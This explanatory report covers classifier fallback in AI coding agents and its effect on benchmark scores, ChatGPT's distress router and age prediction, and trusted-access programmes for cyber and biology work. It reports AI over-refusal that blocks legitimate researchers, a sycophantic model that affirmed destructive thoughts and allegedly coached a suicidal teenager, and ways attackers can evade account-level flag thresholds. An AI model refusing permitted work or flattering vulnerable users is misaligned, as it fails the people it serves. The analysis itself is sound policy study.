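### A flag during a long coding task

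Suppose a developer asks Fable 5.1, through the API, to move an old booking system to a newer version of its programming language. The job takes 600 steps and runs overnight. At step 150, the agent opens a test folder and finds a file that a contractor wrote years ago and the developer has never seen. Its code attacks the system's login page to check that an old flaw is still fixed.

The agent starts updating the file along with everything else. That means making exploit code work on a newer system, so the cybersecurity classifier flags the answer partway through.

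If the developer has not set up a fallback, the job may end with the refusal. The refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitoring system that counts errors will not detect it. Poorly written software could treat the half-finished answer as the result and mark the job complete.

If fallback is on and the software displays text as it arrives, Opus 4.8 takes over in the middle of the answer. It gets the text Fable wrote but not the reasoning behind it. On the next turn, the developer's software also has to drop any tool instruction Fable gave before the switch, such as a file edit, so Opus may have to repeat that step.

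The later steps also go to Opus. If the agent takes a step every 20 seconds, it completes 180 steps in an hour, which brings the job to step 330. The API may then try Fable again, but the contractor's file is still in the conversation and could trigger another flag. Opus might do most of the upgrade because of one file.

A main agent's fallback setting does not carry over when one of its tools calls a second model, for example to run the remaining tests. The second model can then stop with a refusal while the main agent continues. Anthropic therefore advises developers to configure fallback for every such call and to set an alert for when the number of refusals differs from the number of answers from a fallback model.

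Claude Code would switch to Opus automatically. A developer who had turned switching off to avoid weaker code would find in the morning that the job had paused at step 150. Editing the last message may not help, since the agent has already read the file that caused the flag. A new conversation that leaves out the test folder would probably work better, but the developer first has to find out which file caused the flag, and the refusal gives only the category "cyber".

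### Which system a benchmark score describes

Fallback also makes test results harder to read, because the name on the score may not be the name of the model that answered. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects results from June 2026, when Fable 5's fallback was Opus 4.8. The scores for two tests describe several different systems:

| Score | How evaluators treated flagged items | System the score describes |
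|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 93.2% | Retried them on Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together |
| GPQA Diamond, 55.6% | Counted them as wrong | Fable 5 on the API without fallback |
| Agents' Last Exam, 22.8% | Left them out | Fable 5, on the tasks it completed alone |
| Agents' Last Exam, 17.6% | Counted only these | Opus 4.8 after a switch, sometimes with part of the work by Fable 5 |
| Agents' Last Exam, 22.0% | Included them with the rest | Fable 5 in Claude Code, with automatic switching |

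Vals AI's two scores on GPQA Diamond, a well-known science test, put Fable 5 in second place and in 94th. If both come from the same set of answers, they also give a rough estimate of how many questions the classifiers blocked. Opus must have answered at least 37.6% of the questions, the difference between the two scores. Fable must have answered at least the 55.6% it got right, which leaves at most 44.4% for Opus. So the classifiers blocked between about 38% and 44% of the questions, and Opus answered most of those correctly.

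The effect almost disappears in a broader average. On Vals AI's overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. A buyer who looked only at the index would not learn that the model was nearly unusable for some kinds of science without fallback.

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 22.8% on the tasks it completed alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. With the diverted tasks included, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so the classifiers slightly widened GPT-5.5's lead. Comparing the 22.8% with the 17.6% on the diverted tasks does not by itself show how much worse Opus was, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier.

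The published figures for this test are also slightly inconsistent. If the pass rate was 17.6% on the roughly 35% of tasks that Fable 5 reportedly refused and 22.8% on the other 65%, the combined rate would be 21.0%, not the published 22.0%. To get 22.0%, only about 15% of tasks could have been diverted. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

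Someone using Claude Code needs the combined score, and an API customer without fallback needs the score that counts refusals as failures. Neither score is suitable for judging how dangerous the underlying model would be if a jailbreak defeated the classifiers, which requires a test with the safeguards off. The biology results are out of date for today's users, because Anthropic has since narrowed the classifier and changed the fallback model for biology to Opus 5.

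Evaluators can avoid some of this confusion by recording which model gave each answer. In the June tests, Claude Code noted a switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search for it. UK AISI's Inspect now records the model that answered and counts the fallbacks in each task. By default, though, a refusal with no fallback usually scores zero, as if the model had tried the task and failed. Testers can set Inspect to report the refusal as an error instead.

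## Routing conversations about distress and users who may be minors

ChatGPT routes distressed users to a second model that OpenAI picks for the quality of its answers, whereas fallback uses a weaker second model. The person at risk in these conversations is usually the user, and the model's tone can harm them as well as the information it gives, for instance when it agrees with a delusion. A flat refusal would keep dangerous details from a suicidal person, but it would also end the conversation when they might need help.

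### From the first lawsuit to the October 2025 change

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on August 26. In the lawsuit, they say he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and that over thousands of interactions it became his "closest confidant". They allege that it validated his most self-destructive thoughts and offered to draft a suicide letter (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*).

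On the same day, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged two weaknesses in ChatGPT's safeguards. The model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT may give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. The classifiers that block harmful answers had also let some through, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

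A week later, on September 2, OpenAI announced its plan to route conversations that show acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5 Thinking. It argued that these models spend longer working through the context and are harder to manipulate. These are general strengths of reasoning models, and the announcement included no test of how well they respond to people in distress.

In late September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some of their messages with a different model. Users of GPT-4o, an older model that many found warmer than GPT-5, reacted most strongly. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a safety router that could switch emotional conversations to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for them. The router chose a model for each message, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active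 model if the user asked. A GPT-4o user who mentioned a bereavement could therefore get one reply from GPT-5 and the next from GPT-4o.

Turley's description was also broader than the original plan. OpenAI had given acute distress as its example on September 2, but Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", which could cover much of what people discuss with a chatbot.

On October 3, OpenAI changed the router to send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, if the user had chosen a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that the company had updated GPT-5 Instant with guidance from mental health experts, and that it now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. If that comparison is right, specific training can improve responses in these conversations as much as extra reasoning time can.

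OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A California court coordinated the mental health cases against OpenAI the same month, and there were 33 of them by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in October, and many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

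### Evidence that the second model responds better

The main evidence for the October version of GPT-5 comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists from OpenAI's clinician network rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, comparing this version with GPT-4o. OpenAI also used an automated grader to compare it with the August 2025 version on more than 1,000 conversations for each subject.

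| Subject | Undesired responses compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) | Responses rated | August GPT-5 (automated score) | October GPT-5 (automated score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% fewer | 677 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 630 | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 42% fewer | 507 | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' comparison matters most for people rerouted from GPT-4o. The new model did better on every subject, but by much less than the automated scores might suggest. The reductions are also relative, and the announcement doesn't give the starting rates. If GPT-4o had responded badly in 60 of 100 difficult conversations about psychosis, a 39% reduction would still leave about 37 bad responses.

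The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. Two raters who each called half the responses desirable at random would agree 50% of the time. The clinicians' level of agreement is enough to detect a large difference between models, but it also means that what makes a good response to distress is partly a matter of professional opinion.

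The automated scores are less independent because OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, then used them both to train the model and to track its performance. The biggest gains came in psychosis and emotional reliance, two subjects that OpenAI was only then adding to its standard safety tests. High scores on these subjects show that the model learned the company's rules, which experts had reviewed, but not that users fared better afterwards. These figures also don't measure the effect of the September router, because they describe a model that OpenAI released on October 3.

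OpenAI also estimated that responses that fell short of its rules became 65% to 80% less common in live traffic, depending on the subject. The change is harder to measure there because these conversations are rare. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, and 0.15% of that is about 1.35 million people. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of these conversations (the section on thresholds explains why).

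### What outside tests found

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini with 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. O'Brien and Ortutay report that all three regularly refused the six most dangerous questions. ChatGPT consistently answered some indirect questions that the lead author, Ryan McBain, thought should have been treated as warning signs, and Claude answered some of them too. Gemini was the least likely to answer any question about suicide, including requests for basic statistics. McBain suggested that Google might have "gone overboard".

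In this test, Google's Gemini withheld answers across the subject, whereas OpenAI's router keeps the conversation going with a different model. Refusal reduces the chance of a harmful answer, but it also turns away students, relatives and people who want to talk. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and co-author of the study, warned against a rule that blocks anything containing the word suicide. He also criticised chatbots for doing no more than telling people to call a hotline.

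In another test, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. The chatbot usually gave warnings, but it still produced detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury after the researchers said the material was for a presentation or school project.

Both groups published in August 2025, before the router existed, so their results help explain why OpenAI acted but can't show whether the router worked. RAND also tested only single exchanges, although OpenAI had identified long conversations as a weak point.

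### Recognising risk across conversations

In 2026, OpenAI put more emphasis on giving its current models information from earlier in a conversation or from previous conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious concern. If someone talks on Monday about wanting to die and on Wednesday asks a seemingly ordinary question about medicine, the note can make the model more careful with the second request.

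In tests of risk that emerged over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later, unrelated conversation. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes.

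Progress has not been steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports tests with simulated users who keep reacting to the model over a long conversation. On self-harm, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not see a matching increase when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so ordinary use could easily contain too few like them for the problem to show.

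GPT-6 Astra can also draw on what OpenAI calls "safety context", a safeguard that combines signals from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence where typically no single message reveals the user's intention, and reports significant gains on every set of tests. The safeguard lets the user keep the same model, which avoids one of the main complaints about the 2025 router, but OpenAI has to carry sensitive information from one conversation to the next.

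### Objections to the distress router

Many users complained that the router treated ordinary emotion as a danger. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), a user's study of 48 of their own exchanges with ChatGPT, gives the most detailed example. Lex had named the model's persona "Nexus". The model Lex had chosen answered a request to distil ChatGPT's last reply, but a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" took over when Lex wrote "That's amazing, Nexus" before a similar request. A question about how the persona's views differed from the language model's also triggered the router.

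Lex's evidence shows that the router could react to messages with no sign of distress. It is too thin to support Lex's broader conclusion that the router was policing personal relationships with the model, because it comes from one user with an unusual style of conversation, and the two requests came at different points in the chat. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that other users had confirmed similar results.

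OpenAI's later work suggests a possible reason for this. The company treats emotional reliance as a separate risk, and estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. A router that checks for attachment might well react to affection for a named persona. But OpenAI's guide distinguishes healthy engagement from attachment that displaces relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and one affectionate sentence isn't enough to tell which applies.

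Users also objected to losing their chosen model in the middle of a conversation. Turley replied that each switch was temporary and was meant to give answers that followed OpenAI's published rules for its models. If answers are judged by those rules, a wrongly rerouted user loses little, because the second model's answer should be at least as good. But the GPT-4o users cared about the manner of speaking they had chosen, and an abrupt change in tone could feel cold when they were confiding something.

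Some critics called the router patronising and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. Adults can choose to discuss grief with a warm and agreeable model, just as they can choose an agreeable friend. OpenAI's best reply is that GPT-4o had a record of being too agreeable. In spring 2025, the company withdrew an update that had made the model so flattering that it affirmed users' destructive emotions. An off switch would also appeal most to people attached to that behaviour, including some of those the router was meant to help.

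Mehrotra points out that society allows doctors to override a patient's wishes in an emergency, but only when they judge that someone is at high risk. That is a sensible standard for the router. Explicit signs of suicidal intent can justify switching models without asking, because a mistake gives the user only one unwanted reply. Switching is much harder to justify for compliments and questions about a persona. Users rerouted for those messages had good reason to object, particularly as ChatGPT disclosed the switch only when asked.

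### Estimating who is under 18

The distress router reacts to what someone writes in a conversation, whereas age prediction leads to a restriction on the whole account. OpenAI began introducing age prediction on consumer accounts in January 2026. The signals listed in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) are the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user discusses. The system can override the date of birth given at sign-up, and it can change its estimate later.

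Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved users it believes to be under 18 into a separate version, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes. It limits:

- graphic violence and depictions of self-harm
- sexual, romantic or violent roleplay
- risky viral challenges
- material that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards.

The teen version also has no advertising, reminds users to take breaks, and steers them towards working through homework instead of copying an answer. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but they can't read the conversations. Parents may get an alert if OpenAI's system and trained reviewers find signs of serious self-harm, and OpenAI is adding alerts about eating disorders.

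A company's judgment of a user's age can affect who learns that the user is in crisis. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But three weeks later, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a minor was suicidal, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

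The protections work better in some areas than others. On OpenAI's difficult tests of protections for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol met the standard in 98.7% of self-harm cases but only 80.8% of eating disorder cases. OpenAI says Astra improved in all six areas tested, and that some of the largest improvements were in handling eating disorder cases.

An adult who is placed in the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once OpenAI has confirmed that someone is an adult, it stops predicting their age. Users can also email OpenAI to object to how it uses their data for age prediction.

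OpenAI promised in January that wrongly classified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. But according to its help page, adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction moved them out of the adult version, while in other situations the option depends on the account. For a while, a fault in the mobile apps showed the option to people who couldn't use it.

Published information about errors is limited. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, that would be about 12 million minors. OpenAI had planned to let adults generate erotic text, which would have made these mistakes more serious. Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed it indefinitely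 in March 2026.

The opposite error is treating adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed under teen restrictions and saw verification as an invasion of privacy. There is no comparable public rate for this error, but if 800 million of ChatGPT's weekly users are adults, misclassifying even 1% of them would put eight million in the teen version. OpenAI knowingly accepts more of these errors by applying the teen version when it is unsure of a user's age.

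Verification reduces this error but gives users less privacy, a tradeoff Altman acknowledges and considers worthwhile. An adult can let OpenAI keep estimating their age from their habits and topics, or show their face or identity document to another company. Google's YouTube has faced similar problems. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) compares OpenAI's system with the tighter restrictions YouTube began placing on accounts without a verified age in 2025. But a chatbot's records can reveal more than a list of videos, because people describe their problems to it in their own words.

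### A novelist and a teenager

Under Altman's policy, ChatGPT should help an adult with fiction that depicts suicide, but should not discuss suicide or self-harm with a teenager, even for creative writing. Two users who make the same request should therefore be treated differently if one is a minor. For example, a 40-year-old novelist might ask for help with a scene in which a boy finds out that his schoolgirl sister harms herself. A 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth might ask for the same scene, but be writing about herself.

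The age system could easily misjudge both their ages. The novelist has spent months asking about exams, school friendships and strict parents, so her topics may resemble a teenager's. The girl may use an old account and write like an adult. The novelist would then lose help with her book until she verified her age, and the girl would get the help that OpenAI reserves for adults.

Making the system more cautious would catch more teenagers like her but also restrict more novelists. Based on the stakes alone, that is the right direction, because the novelist loses some time and privacy while the girl could lose her life. But it would still miss some teenagers, and researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate easily got past ChatGPT's warnings by inventing a purpose for their requests. The newspaper column *A Bad Reason for ChatGPT to Talk About Suicide* objects to the fiction exception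 partly because age limits are unlikely to keep teenagers out, given how badly similar efforts have worked on social media.

Some protections don't depend on estimating the user's age correctly. By default, ChatGPT should not give anyone instructions for suicide, and the novelist doesn't need them to write about the brother's shock, the silence at dinner and the drive to hospital. Signs of distress can also change the response at any age. If the girl has written elsewhere that she feels hopeless, a safety summary could lead ChatGPT to stop drafting and ask how she is.

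The same summary could mislead ChatGPT about the novelist. After weeks of work on the book, her conversations contain many passages about self-harm, some in the first person. If the summary records the despair but not that it belongs to a character, ChatGPT may start treating her as a person in crisis. Proving that she is 40 would not correct that mistake, because adults can be suicidal too.

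## Loosening or tightening restrictions for particular accounts

Since a penetration tester and an intruder can send the same request, developers also look for evidence about the person asking. They can collect it in advance through trusted access or draw it from the account's recent activity.

AI developers first gave trusted access to groups they picked themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic was already vetting some users by hand and giving them models without its classifier restrictions. It looked at whether each user's organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had sound information security. Nolan (2026) reported that companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft would get Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to prepare their defences (*Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The programme, Project Glasswing, started with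 about 50 organisations, and Anthropic added 150 more in June, including some in power, water and healthcare (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic's open programme is the Cyber Verification Program. Both companies take applications from people they have never dealt with, so they need a way to decide which applicants to believe.

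### How an applicant gets access

An independent researcher who wants Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier, must have a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device needed to sign in. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. OpenAI introduced this rule for individuals in autumn 2026, probably because anyone who stole an approved account would also get its looser restrictions. The applicant must also be at least 18 and in a region where OpenAI offers the programme.

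The researcher can then start the identity check. For its own programme, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number.

Applicants also describe their security work. Anyone can write a convincing description, so Anthropic asks for outside evidence at the higher tiers. A company's own red team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must also provide proof of the company's security programme, such as a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

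OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion probably favours well-known researchers and large firms. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

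Approval usually has no effect until someone turns the access on. In the Codex app, the Daybreak toggle is off by default, so an approved tester who doesn't turn it on gets the same refusals as everyone else. At Anthropic's higher tiers, an administrator assigns access to particular people, up to 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. If a company using the API exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit. These rules keep one team's approval from extending to the whole company.

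At every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI have different rules for firms that test clients' systems. Anthropic's approval covers only the applicant's own systems and independent bug bounty research. A firm needs a second approval to work for customers, and Anthropic aims to decide on that in about a week. OpenAI lets approved users test any system they have explicit permission to test, but they can't pass the access on to their customers.

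### What the tiers unlock

These were the main terms in late 2026:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of the work it covers | General models with looser safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Also GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
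| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | The same |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The same |

An individual can get Anthropic's strongest model, but only for the narrower work that Defense Access covers. OpenAI rarely gives individuals the less restricted version of Astra. Anthropic can offer the same models at every tier because it adjusts the safeguards around them.

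The access a tier grants can change while its name stays the same. Daybreak Blue unlocked most exploit tasks on GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's launch tests, but under the current terms, Blue users outside a Red-approved organisation get the standard safeguards on that model. OpenAI has said it is working to bring the looser version to Blue, but GPT-6.2 Astra still requires Red.

Removing the classifiers may not be enough, because the model's own training can still lead it to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and offered only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The previous Cyber model completed 57.3%, and security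 researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

That test mostly measures willingness. In another OpenAI test, which asked models to find vulnerabilities and report on them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

One of OpenAI's example requests is for a Mac tool that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The request doesn't specify whose computer the tool is for, and a thief could send it unchanged, so at this tier OpenAI relies heavily on having approved the right people.

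### Biology and chemistry

Both companies have been slower to open trusted access in biology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research, while its other restrictions remain. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's launch announcement from September 2026, reports that the company had enrolled only the first participants, in partnership with the US government, and planned to open the programme to the wider field later.

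OpenAI has a similar program for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Approved users can get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, according to *Life science research special access program*. The company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

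At OpenAI, an independent security researcher can at least apply for Daybreak Blue, but a biologist without an institution has no comparable option. OpenAI can inspect a laboratory's biosafety procedures, while a lone biologist may have nothing similar to show. This makes the institutional requirement easier to defend, but it still excludes people because of where they work.

### When recent activity counts against an account

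Developers can also tighten restrictions on an account without asking the user for anything. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced account-wide checks that covered even requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, these checks could carry over between ChatGPT and Codex. For example, a programmer whose security work in Codex had triggered the checks might then wait longer when asking ChatGPT for a recipe.

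The extra checks are temporary, but further risky-looking activity can extend them. OpenAI therefore gives no fixed duration.

When OpenAI withdraws API access because of suspicious activity, the restriction normally lasts seven days. If a business customer does not send a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation. With identifiers, it can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A company that runs a coding tutor for 10,000 students without identifiers could therefore lose access for a week because of one student.

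On GPT-6 Astra, accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get wider monitoring and stricter refusals on cybersecurity. OpenAI's announcement gives no criteria for that judgement, so an honest user whose account is restricted can't easily tell what to change.

TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in 2025 that Anthropic also removed users who consistently tried to jailbreak its models. Repeated jailbreak attempts are better evidence of bad intent than repeated questions about security, although people who test safeguards for a living make them too.

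### Why counting flags catches honest specialists

Suppose a security worker and an ordinary user each send 1,400 requests a week, and both are honest. The classifier flags 1% of the security worker's requests and 0.01% of the ordinary user's. On average, they get:

- Security worker: 1,400 × 0.01 = 14 flags a week
- Ordinary user: 1,400 × 0.0001 = 0.14 flags a week

The developer restricts any account that reaches five flags in a week. If the flags are independent, the standard formula for counting rare events gives the security worker's chance of staying below five:

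e^−14 × (1 + 14 + 14²/2 + 14³/6 + 14⁴/24) ≈ 0.0018

The security worker therefore reaches the limit in about 99.8% of weeks, while the ordinary user has about a one in 2.5 million chance of reaching it. If the restriction ended only after a week below the limit, the security worker would wait more than ten years on average for it to end.

The developer could raise the limit to 24, which the security worker would reach in just under 1% of weeks. But an attacker who sends only 20 requests a week, half of which the classifier flags, would average ten flags, fewer than the honest security worker. A limit of five would catch the attacker in more than 99% of weeks, but a limit of 24 never would.

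Ranking the accounts by the share of their requests that are flagged, instead of the count, would reverse the order, since the classifier flags 50% of the attacker's requests and 1% of the security worker's. The attacker could evade this rule by adding 980 harmless requests, which would also lower their share to about 1%.

Flags are often not independent, which makes ordinary users more likely to reach the limit. Suppose that flags always come in runs of five because an alarming file stays in the conversation, as in the earlier coding example. The ordinary user still averages 0.14 flags a week, but now has about a 2.8% chance of reaching the limit in any week and about a 77% chance of reaching it at least once in a year. A developer can reduce this problem by counting each run as one event.

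These flag rates and limits are invented, and OpenAI refers only to "certain thresholds" for its own system. But the calculation shows why a low false-positive rate per request doesn't protect people who work in a restricted field every day, and why trusted access matters to them. Once the developer has evidence about the person, it can give less weight to the number of flags. Specialists who can't get approved may face the same restriction repeatedly.

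### Identity documents, stored data and waiting

Some users may not want to provide this evidence. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the ID and selfie stay with Persona, the outside company that also handles age checks for OpenAI. Anthropic can view the records when needed, such as to review an appeal, but does not copy the images to its own systems. Some users distrust Persona's data retention policies and object to its ties to Peter Thiel, an investor in both Persona and Anthropic, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*. A security researcher who works under a pseudonym may also be reluctant to link their legal name to records of how they break into software.

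Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out digital IDs, photocopies and temporary paper documents, so someone who has no other accepted ID while waiting for a replacement passport can't complete the check.

Data retention worries companies more. In June 2026, Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) points out. Penetration testers have particular reason to worry, because their requests may describe flaws that a client hasn't yet fixed, and anyone who stole those records could use the flaws to break in.

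Anthropic has since relaxed the rule, but it still requires data retention in the Cyber Verification Program by default so that it can look for misuse. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Individuals are unlikely to benefit from either arrangement. OpenAI treats data retention as a separate setting that Daybreak doesn't change, but customers who want GPT-6 Cyber without data retention need an additional safety system.

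Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team decisions take longer. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews every organisation in depth with the US government. A two-week wait is reasonable for a firm planning next quarter's tests but far too long for someone responding to a break-in, unless they applied beforehand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that access while Anthropic considers the rest of the application.

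Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. After a technical mistake in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue and told them to apply again. It apologised but didn't promise to restore their access. Its support staff can't override a verification decision.

### Who is left out

Anthropic's evidence rules are hardest on new firms. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm can show an accreditation, full membership of a recognised incident-response forum, or recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a vulnerability. The alternative route requires a business registration at least a year old. Suppose three experienced testers left their employer eight months ago and founded a company that has none of these credentials in its own name. They would have to wait another four months to use the alternative route. Until then, they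 could apply for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing.

The rule does make fraud harder. A criminal can register a company in an afternoon, but needs more time and effort to acquire a year's history, two certified testers and a plausible client report. The rule is a weaker obstacle to a government's hackers, who could probably set up a company that meets every condition.

Independent researchers can't get the highest tiers of either programme, whatever their record. This may be because an employer can require background checks, control its employees' devices and discipline anyone who misuses the access. But much security research comes from people working alone. A bug bounty hunter may be able to confirm a flaw with Defense Access but be unable to apply for the tier needed to develop the full exploit.

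Access also depends on location. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations. Governments have an interest in who gets these models, and Anthropic earlier had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone under export controls because it could not verify users' nationality. But hospitals in excluded countries run much of the same software as others, and attackers can reach them just as easily. Project Glasswing is a partial exception, since its June 2026 expansion covered more than 15 countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

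Forrester also warned of a widening divide between organisations that can get and afford Mythos and those that can't. The companies have tried to reduce the cost:

- OpenAI is offering $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations to apply for subsidised access, with no guarantee of approval.
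- Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. It is also putting Mythos into other companies' security products, so that more defenders can use its results without direct access to the model.

Credits help poor organisations that meet the conditions, but not those that are too new or in an ineligible country. Access through a product may help more of these organisations if they need patches and alerts rather than exploits.

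### Are the costs justified?

OpenAI's main argument for trusted access is that approved defenders need strong models before attackers start using AI for fast, fully autonomous attacks, which it expects them to do. Ordinary safeguards hinder defenders' work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. A tiered programme lets a developer help some defenders without loosening the restrictions for everyone.

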